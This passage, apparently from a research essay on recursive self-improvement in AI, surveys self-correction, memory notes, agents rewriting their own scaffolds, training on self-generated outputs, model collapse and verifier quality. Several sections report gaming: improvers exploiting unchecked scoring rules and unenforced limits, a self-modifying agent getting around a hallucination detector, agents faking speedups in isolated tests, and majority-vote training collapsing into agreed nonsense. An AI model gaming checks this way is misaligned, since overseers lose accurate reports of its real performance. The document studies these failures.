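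This is hard to reconcile with the negative result that Chen, Wang and Qu report, that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That result is best read as a finding about earlier models. It comes from studies around 2023, in which researchers typically asked a model for an answer and then asked it to review that answer, without hinting whether it was wrong. Those models had little training in this kind of review, and they often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Developers now train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer after a long chain of reasoning. A model that makes a mistake partway through can still earn the full reward if it finds the mistake and corrects it, so training favours chains that include such corrections.

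Theory suggests another reason why reviewing a bare answer went so badly. He and colleagues consider a model that judges a piece of reasoning in one pass. If each written step follows from a few earlier steps, as in the list of ball positions, the model can check all the steps at the same time. If it receives only the final answer, it has no steps to check, and judging the answer in one pass is as hard as solving the problem in one pass. A model should therefore be much better at reviewing full working than conclusions alone, and best if it can write out a new chain of reasoning during the review.

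Outside checks still matter a good deal. OpenAI's agents could test ideas by running code, and Lean checked the finished proof, so their success doesn't show that a model can correct itself without outside feedback.

Rereading its own output also can't correct a model's mistakes about what it sees. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, showed models short videos in which three identical cups changed places five times. All the existing models they tested in early 2026 did about as well as guessing. Some of the stronger ones wrote careful, logical lists of the swaps, but they included swaps that never happened and based each later step on them. After Liu and Lee fine-tuned an open model, Molmo2, to write down where the objects were over time, it got more than 90% right.

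### What is left when the session ends

The operational loop is fast, but it doesn't change the weights. Whatever an agent works out exists only as text in its context, which has a maximum length. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore warn that the very long chains behind their strongest result are probably impractical for a large model. When a context fills up, the program running the model can have it write a summary and continue from that, but the summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter.

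When the session ends, the program usually starts the next one without any of this text. A model that spent an hour finding out why a piece of software crashes will need another hour to do so in the next session, unless something has saved the explanation.

Many chatbots and agents therefore have a "memory". The program saves notes, often written by the model for this purpose, and adds those that seem relevant to the context of a later session. This is still an operational loop, since the notes come back as input, but the change now lasts as long as the notes do. It can even outlast the weights, because a new model can read an old model's notes.

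A useful note doesn't improve the weights, but the system of weights and notes together does improve if notes from earlier sessions make later ones go better. It seems reasonable to call that self-improvement, as most people would for a laboratory that keeps good records. The argument about fixed weights and Turing machines also shows that text can in principle add as much ability as training can.

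Most of this improvement is narrow, though. For example, some agents produced the Euler solution and others then started from it. It may well have helped them with a neighbouring problem, although OpenAI doesn't report how much, but it wouldn't help an agent fix a database. Notes about method, such as a reminder to test a conjecture on small cases first, could help more widely. They can also do more damage, because a mistaken note lasts as long as a correct one and comes back in every session that uses it.

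Self-improvement is recursive only if the notes make the system better at producing its next improvement, which notes about fluids don't do. The notes could do this, for instance, by recording which kinds of notes had been useful or which machine-learning experiments were worth running. Researchers could check for this with a version of Chen, Zhu and Zheng's swap test, giving the same model its early notes in one trial and its later notes in another, then comparing the notes it writes next. If the later notes keep leading to better ones, recursive self-improvement is possible within a single generation, at a speed that depends on how much useful text the system can keep and find again.

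## Agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model

A saved note helps only when the model reads it and acts on it, but the scaffold, the software around the model, affects every task. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, which language models write well, a model can rewrite its own.

Most experiments of this kind follow the same cycle. A model reads the scaffold's code, often together with records of failed tasks, then proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files, and writes the new version. A program runs that version on test tasks and scores it, and a rule determines whether it is kept. The next round starts from one of the kept versions. The loop delay, the time it takes to write and test one version, is usually hours.

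### The early experiments

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes some code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. Since the improver is itself code, they ran it on itself. Let $I_t$ be the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ the language model. Then

$$I_{t+1} = I_t(\hat{u}, I_t, L), \qquad \hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i, L)\big)$$

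where $s_i$ is a starting solution to task $i$ and $u_i$ scores solutions to that task. In words, an improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces for $n$ other tasks.

With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data rose over the first few rounds. One of the improved improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. It scored 75% to the original's 21% on random logic problems, but only 22% to 21% on an assignment problem. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop made the average score worse, and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more.

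*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the cycle to a whole coding agent, relying on test results instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Its first agent could do little more than run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the program picked a version from an archive. That version read the logs of its own test runs, chose a feature to add, and wrote it into its own code. Any new version that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

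The run took 80 rounds and about two weeks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software. Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might have tried, such as letting the agent replace one passage in a file rather than the whole file, or letting it make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

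### Two systems from 2026

AIDE², from the company Weco, applies the cycle to an agent that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an outer agent to rewrite the code of an inner agent, which worked on tasks such as training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. The inner agent could see one score while it worked, but the outer loop kept a rewrite only if the results were better on hidden data. Every version had the same budget in dollars, so none could do better just by spending more.

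In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Seven was a good result for this method, since two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent also scored higher than the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. Its lead was clear on programming contests (1,790 points against 1,511) and slight on two machine-learning benchmarks. On a weather-forecasting task it scored 0.79 against 0.40, but the human-built agent's results there varied a lot across only three runs. One important change was to give the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On some benchmarks this made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of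 a run, so the same budget allowed more attempts.

ELITE, the other 2026 system, doesn't score its candidates on tasks (Ren, Rong and colleagues, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). In each round, a model proposes seven changes and implements each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the seven programs, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a new version that combines them. Scripts check that this version runs and handles its tools properly. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

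Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants score. All three started from the same scaffold and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each score is the percentage of tasks a method solved, averaged over three runs.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours to produce |
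|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

The two older methods used results on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. They gained 27 and 28 percentage points on those tasks but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE gained nearly as much on the 60 tasks without using those results, and it gained 9 and 5 points on the other two benchmarks.

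ELITE gained almost as much on the 60 tasks as the older methods did, so the older methods' gains aren't clear evidence that they memorised the tasks. The starting scaffold may have been a bad fit for SWE-bench Pro. But for a system that is supposed to improve in general, the last two columns of scores matter more than the first, and they make the headline rise from 60.0% to 85.6% look less impressive.

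### Better at the task, or better at improving?

These gains last, but they are recursive only if the improved system is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that a coding agent meets this condition with almost no extra work, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) is based on a similar hope that better coding will help with later improvements and the gains will compound.

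The best evidence for this is a comparison in which Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes. The best score was then 39.0%, against 50.0% in the full system, where each agent modified itself. Only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. So the later agents do seem to have been better improvers than the original. However, Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system, and only on another benchmark, so some of the 11-point difference could be luck.

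Another comparison suggests that the archive mattered more than self-modification. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the score reached only 23.0%. Humans wrote the code for the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that an agent is better at producing improved agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between how well agents do on coding benchmarks and how much their descendants improve, so its system uses the descendants' scores to decide which agents to develop further.

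AIDE² is less recursive than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests. Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent was Weco's human-built agent, which edited the seven accepted versions but was never replaced by one. As with the robot skills discussed earlier, the recursion applied to what was being edited, not to the agent doing the editing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* does not count an earlier system as self-improving for the same reason, because one agent did the tasks and a separate agent did the improving.

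Srikanth and colleagues did test the missing step, by comparing the fifth accepted agent with the human-built agent in the outer role. They ran each agent three times, from the same starting point and for 50 rounds. This is close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got near its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the human-built one. It might be a faster improver, but the runs varied too much to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much.

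卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes Weco's scale for self-improvement claims in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human research and development. At Level 2, the improved agent is better at making further improvements, and at Level 3, progress speeds up on a constant budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE², which seems right.

For ELITE, Ren and colleagues measured how well the versions coded but not how well they improved their successors, so the results don't show whether the improvement was recursive.

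### Scores that rise without improvement

In all four systems, people wrote the test that provides feedback on the changes. This is true even of ELITE, which has "evaluation-free" in its paper's title but uses scripts that check whether a new version works. When Ren and colleagues removed those scripts, the average score on SWE-bench Pro after a full run was 59.4%, slightly below the starting score. A model that reads code carefully apparently doesn't need task scores, but it does need some check that the code runs.

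A researcher whom Der Spiegel (2026) identifies as Yang also says that if an AI system can't tell whether its own work is good, its self-improvement loop may stop after one round. Yang adds that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. This is only partly true of these agents, because they choose their own changes, though people decide which code they can change.

A human-written test can also have flaws, and a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to exploit them. Zelikman and colleagues scored their puzzle by accuracy, but their code didn't check the shape of the list of answers, so one "improvement" scored over 1,000% by returning a list of the wrong shape. In another trial, they stated limits on the number of calls to the model but didn't enforce them. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Selection by score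 is enough to produce these results, even if the model isn't trying to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues found a case that looks more like evasion. Their model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this behavior, which they detected using hidden markers in the logs. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system sometimes got around the detector instead of making the model's answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

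Hidden tests catch many false improvements. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² scored and rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible score but were no better on the hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues also had their agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that the run had not used. They counted a result as gaming if the program was faster in an isolated test but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, in real training. The starting agent did this in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%. The loop reduced gaming even though it was not designed to, but the final rate is still high.

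### How the gains compare with those of a new model

One way to compare scaffolds with new models is to estimate how much extra training computation would have given the same gain. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues did this for a range of published techniques used after the main training run. They estimated that most gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If this is roughly right, a good scaffold can improve a system as much as a substantially larger training run would. But some of these techniques involve fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Each technique also helps with only some tasks, so multiplying the figures together would be a mistake.

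The experiments above allow a more direct comparison, because several of them put different models into the same scaffold. The results are mixed. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score about as much, to 32.0%, and the evolved scaffold raised Sonnet's score only to 33.3%.

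By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, scored only 19.0% on SWE-bench with the crude starting scaffold but 59.5% with the evolved one. This suggests that a better model sometimes needs a good scaffold to show its ability.

Srikanth and colleagues found both patterns with one pair of scaffolds. On the programming contests, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting scaffold on the same budget. The comparison puts the starting scaffold at a slight disadvantage, since 48 of its runs ended early when the history became too long for the model. On a machine-learning benchmark, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds.

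### Whether the gains level off

The gains probably level off while the weights stay fixed, though the evidence is thin. Ren and colleagues followed one ELITE run for ten rounds, five of which produced an accepted version. The first accepted version solved 49 of the 60 tasks, up from 36. The next four together added only three more, which could easily be noise, and two of them lowered the score.

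AIDE² shows signs of the same thing. Its last two accepted rewrites clearly helped on only one of the four outside benchmarks. In the later test of the outer agents, both groups of runs had average final grades within 0.004 of the original run's, even though they started from its fifth accepted version and searched for 50 more rounds. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if this model could not score above about 0.78 on these tasks.

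One experiment, however, showed no obvious slowdown. Ren and colleagues also applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score on the 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted version, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Benchmarks also have a maximum score, so a curve can flatten because few unsolved tasks remain rather than because the agent has stopped improving.

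Still, these improvements probably have a limit. As the previous section explained, fixed weights could in principle run any program given the right text, but the model has to find that text. Zhang and colleagues say that the frozen model's abilities limit their system, and GPT-3.5, which failed to improve its own improver, is an extreme example. A better scaffold can remove obstacles such as a clumsy editing tool or an overlong prompt, but once the obvious obstacles are gone, the remaining failures are more likely to be ones the model doesn't know how to fix.

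### What is left of the speed limit

These experiments refute premise 1 for any system that includes its scaffold. In them, the system's own output makes a lasting change to the system and improves its performance on tasks that weren't used to choose the change.

Each round of the loop is also much shorter than the interval between generations. AIDE² proposed a rewrite about every two hours and accepted one about once a day, while ELITE completed ten rounds in about five hours. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Testing seems to be the main cost. Huxiu cites an estimate that checking the results accounts for 75% to 94% of the total cost of such loops. ELITE saved most of its time by skipping the task scores.

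But a short loop delay gives fast progress only while there are useful changes left to find. Suppose new models arrive every six months, and a search over scaffolds finds nearly everything useful in the first two weeks. Running the search ten times faster would deliver the same gain less than two weeks sooner, and the system would still need new weights to improve much further. That gain might be large, and some of it would carry over to the next model, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But over several years, the pace of improvement would depend mostly on new models.

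The weak conclusion, that self-improvement can go only as fast as new generations arrive, is therefore wrong but could be nearly right in the long run. A scaffold that kept getting better at improving itself, so that each round made the next more productive, would overturn it completely. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point advantage over the version with a fixed improver is a hint that this can happen for a while. In the one direct test on an AI research agent, improving the improver made no clear difference.

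## Models trained on their own outputs

Once a system has made all the helpful changes to its scaffold, it needs new weights to improve much further, and training on its own outputs can help produce them. In a training loop, the model generates outputs, a filter or score selects the good ones, and a training algorithm changes the weights to make similar outputs more likely. The changed model then generates the next batch.

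The filter determines which way the model moves. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat it as a reweighting. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $y$ for task $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts it. The accepted outputs then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')}$$

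and training pulls the model towards $q$.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and a filter accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 27 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so the training set is 79% correct. If the next model reproduced that mix perfectly, filtering its answers the same way would produce a training set that is 97% correct. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Real training is much less efficient, but it has the same limits. A filter that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers leaves the share of correct answers at 30%, and if the model never solves the problem, the filter has no correct answers to keep.

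### From self-play to checkable rewards

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi without studying any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. In each position, a search uses the network to look ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the results of the games. A better network makes the next search better, so the gains build on each other. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

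This works so well in board games because they have two features that most tasks lack. The rules determine who won, however strong the program becomes. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage, so the program always has games it could either win or lose.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a similar loop for language models. A model writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set of questions and answers supplied by people. STaR keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and fine-tunes the model on it. If the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The hints let it learn from questions it couldn't otherwise answer.

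Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the standard version. A program compares each answer $y$ with the known solution and gives it a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

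$$A(y) = r(y) - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the model's average reward on that problem. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If it always succeeds or always fails, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from the problem. The useful problems are therefore those that the model sometimes solves, and developers need harder ones as it improves.

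In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the model gives 32 answers to each of 16 problems, the algorithm uses those answers to update the weights, and the updated model produces the next 512 answers. A run of 500 such steps trains the model on its own outputs 500 times, so a single generation can go through hundreds of rounds of feedback before release.

### Why training on outputs can do harm

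A model that trained on its own unfiltered outputs and copied them perfectly would stay the same. In practice, each round of training uses a limited number of outputs, so some of the rarer ones are missing by chance.

A toy model shows what follows. It consists of ten slips of paper, numbered 1 to 10, and produces an output when someone draws a slip, reads it and puts it back. To train the successor, someone draws ten times and writes the results on ten new slips. Any given number has a 35% chance of missing from the new set, and once it is missing, it can't return. The variance $V$, which measures how spread out the numbers are, shrinks on average by

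$$E[V_{k+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) V_k$$

per round, where $n$ is the number of slips. It starts at 8.25 and falls on average to 7.4 after one round, 2.9 after ten and 0.04 after fifty. By then, all ten slips almost always show the same number, which could be any of the original ten.

This process is called model collapse, and the toy example suggests how to prevent it. With 1,000 slips, 95% of the variance would remain after fifty rounds. With ten slips and a one-in-ten chance that each new slip comes from the original set, the average variance would level off at about 5.2 instead of falling towards zero. A modest supply of fresh data can therefore stop the collapse, though some variety is still lost.

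Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that repeated training on unfiltered outputs shifted the distribution of the models' outputs and made some kinds of output disappear.

Many early studies used small models and no filter, while the studies that found gains usually used stronger models, carefully written prompts and some selection. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, therefore tested larger models trained on their own unfiltered text. They used the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. The model started each text from nothing, or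 from 3 or 64 tokens of its original training text.

Average scores on six benchmarks fell in all these conditions. By the third round, the smaller model's score had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Training on a billion tokens of existing text raised the smaller model's score and left the larger one's about the same, so the generated text seems to have caused the decline. However, the larger model briefly got better at predicting its original training text, and one version of the smaller model matched the starting score after a single round of training on text selected by how well the model could predict it.

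These losses are much smaller than the word "collapse" suggests. They may also have a different cause from the one in the toy example, because Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the scores. They think the scores fell because the generated text was of lower quality. Their GPT-4o judge rated the original training text above the generated text in most comparisons, and more often in later rounds.

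### Filters that don't help enough

Song and colleagues found much larger losses in four models that write code. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Outside filters checked either that a program compiled (that a computer could parse it) or that it wasn't too short or repetitive. Self-filters used the model's own scores. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, with the better filter of each kind.

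| Model | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, outside filter | Round 5, self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their theory supports this, because filtering with a model that approves of everything it is likely to write has the same effect as not filtering. They saw signs of this in one self-filter, whose approval scores rose while the programs got worse. But self-filters did best for three of the four models in the table, so it doesn't show that outside filters are better.

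A likely explanation is that the outside filters checked the wrong thing. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still not solve the problem. In terms of the earlier example, the check accepts many wrong answers, so it barely improves the odds that an accepted answer is correct. An outside filter helps only if it contains information about the goal.

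### When the model's majority is the answer key

Shafayat and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which the training signal comes entirely from the model but is quite informative about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by reinforcement learning without an answer key. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they treated the most common final answer as correct. For example, if 14 of the 32 answers ended in 42 and no other final answer was as common, those 14 received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

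This works at first because the majority answer from several attempts is usually more reliable than the answer from a single attempt. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. With each training set, its peak score was about twice the original model's score. With two of the sets, its peak score roughly matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

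The gains lasted longer on some problem sets than on others. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the true answers kept improving slowly. Accuracy also collapsed on an easier set after more than two passes through the problems. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the maximum reward because all its attempts agreed.

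The researchers could avoid the collapse by using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed it. A third remedy, more relevant to recursion, was to have the original model vote once on all the problems and keep those answers fixed, instead of letting the improving model vote again at each step. Training became more stable, and the results were about as good.

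This suggests that the better model's votes added little. If so, most of the gain came from training the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting over 32 attempts. This is real self-improvement, and it persists in the weights, but it is limited by what the original model could find by voting.

### How good the verifier has to be

These cases differ in what information enters the loop from outside and whether it stays reliable as the model changes. AlphaZero gets this information from the rules of the game, STaR gets it from an answer key, and a proof checker provides it for mathematics. OLMo-2 got almost no outside information. The majority vote stayed informative only until the model learned to make its attempts agree.

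Yi and colleagues studied verifiers with useful but imperfect knowledge. In their simplest case, a model estimates an unknown quantity, generates data from its estimate, and re-estimates the quantity from the data that the verifier accepts. The estimate converges to the verifier's belief rather than the true value. Suppose the true value is 2.0 and the verifier's belief centres on 2.1. This process will greatly improve a model that starts at 3.0 but worsen one that starts at 2.05. A stricter filter changes how fast the estimate converges, but not its final value.

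They found similar behaviour in a small image generator first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on outputs that passed a verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, its digits degraded badly.

An imperfect verifier can still be good enough for some purposes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes theoretical work on when such a verifier is enough to reach the best possible classification, which depends on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. But a verifier with a consistent bias will eventually limit the model's improvement, and human judges of essays or research plans surely have consistent biases.

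Training on verified outputs can still take a model beyond human knowledge in some fields. A person can write a proof checker without knowing the proofs it will accept, or program the rules of chess without knowing the best moves. In such fields, a model can learn from outputs that are better than anything in its original training data. This weakens premise 3, the claim that each generation brings only a limited gain, but only where the checks are reliable and the model produces enough successful outputs to learn from.

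### Changing the weights within hours

SEAL, a 2025 method whose name comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models*, shortens the training loop by making small updates instead of waiting for a full training run. According to *Recursive Self-Editing*, the model writes its own training examples and chooses training settings, and a standard fine-tuning algorithm then determines how each of a small set of added weights changes. However, SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode.

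The "self-rewriting" experiment by Fan and colleagues went further and removed the training algorithm, so the model had to work out for itself which numbers to change. In one session, it noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens, while those that it finished were nearly always correct. It compared its internal activity on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and found a direction $u$ that separated them. It then weakened this direction in two of its weight matrices:

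$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\, u u^{\top} W$$

This edit raised accuracy on new problems by 1.1 percentage points. An even simpler edit, which raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, produced a larger gain of 6.6 points. It also reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching the limit. The larger gain therefore probably came mostly from the model finishing more answers, not from it getting better at mathematics.

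The model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with random noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. Without knowing where the damage was, the original model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix, capped the extreme values there and in some other matrices, and brought accuracy back to 33%. This is impressive, but fixing a single planted fault is easier than finding a new ability.

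In *Recursive Self-Editing*, each edited model writes the next edit. In every round, the current model read its answers to 500 new problems, and eight separate sessions each proposed an edit. The procedure kept the best one if it raised accuracy on 500 hidden problems. Over five rounds, accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points.

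Choosing the best of eight on the same problems every time exaggerates the gain. On 500 problems that played no part in the choice, accuracy rose only from 76.30% to 77.75%, equivalent to about seven more correct answers, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also has no comparison in which the original model writes all the edits, so it can't show that the edited models were better editors. Although the loop is recursive, there is little evidence so far that the recursion helps.

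Live products provide much more feedback. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab by reinforcement learning on the suggestions programmers accept or reject. This method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each new version before collecting data for the next training step. Cursor says releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

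Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor says it collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and can produce a new version every five hours. The company described this process in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a site for machine-learning engineers.

An update every five hours challenges premises 1 and 4, at least for Composer. If each new set of weights counts as a generation, the generation interval has already shrunk from months to hours. If only a major release counts, outputs are changing the weights within a generation. The updates still depend on people, because the signal comes from programmers who use the product. The updates also start from a model that took much longer to train. Composer 2.5 began with the open weights of the Chinese model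 Kimi 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. Cursor's practice shows that the loop can be fast, but not that it could replace the longer training run or that the model gets better at improving itself.

### Why models don't yet learn continually

Each of these methods improves a model at a fairly narrow task. A person who starts a new job learns from a few examples and conversations, and usually doesn't forget how to do the old one. Nobody has a general way to give a deployed model the same ability.

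One obstacle is forgetting, because the same weights support many abilities and training on new material does not by itself protect the old ones. Suppose a weight would ideally be 2 for French and 5 for chemistry, and earlier training on both has left it at 3. Further training on chemistry alone will push it towards 5, and nothing in the chemistry data will show that French is getting worse. Developers can mix in old data, limit the size of the changes or test the model before they release it. *Recursive Self-Editing* caps how far each edit may move a matrix and counts the problems the model stops solving after an edit as well as those it starts solving. But mixing in old data adds computation to each update, strict limits also restrict what the model can learn, and tests detect losses only in the abilities they cover.

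Models also need many examples to learn something well in training. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that current models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If a model invented something equally important, a few write-ups in the next training set would not teach the next model about it nearly as well. The developer would have to generate many varied examples. In the meantime, the model could keep notes on the invention in its context, because models learn much more efficiently from context than from training.

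The third difficulty is getting a reliable signal. Cursor can see within seconds whether a user accepts a line of code, but most work doesn't produce such clear feedback. A company that let its model learn from everything it did would also have to keep checking that the model retained the effects of its safety training and other wanted behaviour.

### Whether useful data would run out

A self-improving system might run short of useful training data. Developers have got much of their best data from people, by selecting good text, paying experts to record how they work, and turning existing software into exercises. Once models are better than the experts, this source no longer helps much, and the models must produce better data than any that exists. Transformer reports that synthetic data works fairly well in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Outside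 those fields, developers depend more on human judgement. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that the shortage of human experts severely limits that work.

Forethought accepts that this will slow progress, but argues that it won't stop progress from accelerating. Losing human data makes the first step beyond human level harder, but it also makes every later step harder by about the same factor. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, the times become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each improvement still takes less time than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

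The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If it grew by half with every step, progress would slow down, with the three improvements taking 18, 20 and 23 months. A constant handicap seems plausible for mathematics, because a proof checker works just as well on a superhuman proof as on a student's. It seems less plausible where people do the checking, because their judgement gets less useful as the outputs go further beyond what they understand. Forethought answers that models could think for longer to produce better examples, and write tests and marking schemes for each other. This might work, but a model's marking scheme can also drift from what people wanted, as the majority vote did.

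Reed's deeper objection, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), is that systems get good at what they can practise, and for most tasks the records they would need don't exist. The internet is full of advice on strategy games and commentary on politics, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things well. Learning more efficiently doesn't help if there is no data. Reed thinks simulation doesn't help enough either, because the answer often depends on the choices of customers, voters or opponents, which nobody knows until they make them. New problems therefore have to come from slow and expensive contact with the world.

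Reed takes the title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that a system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without getting much better at anything else. Reed's best evidence comes from coding, supposedly the easy case, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

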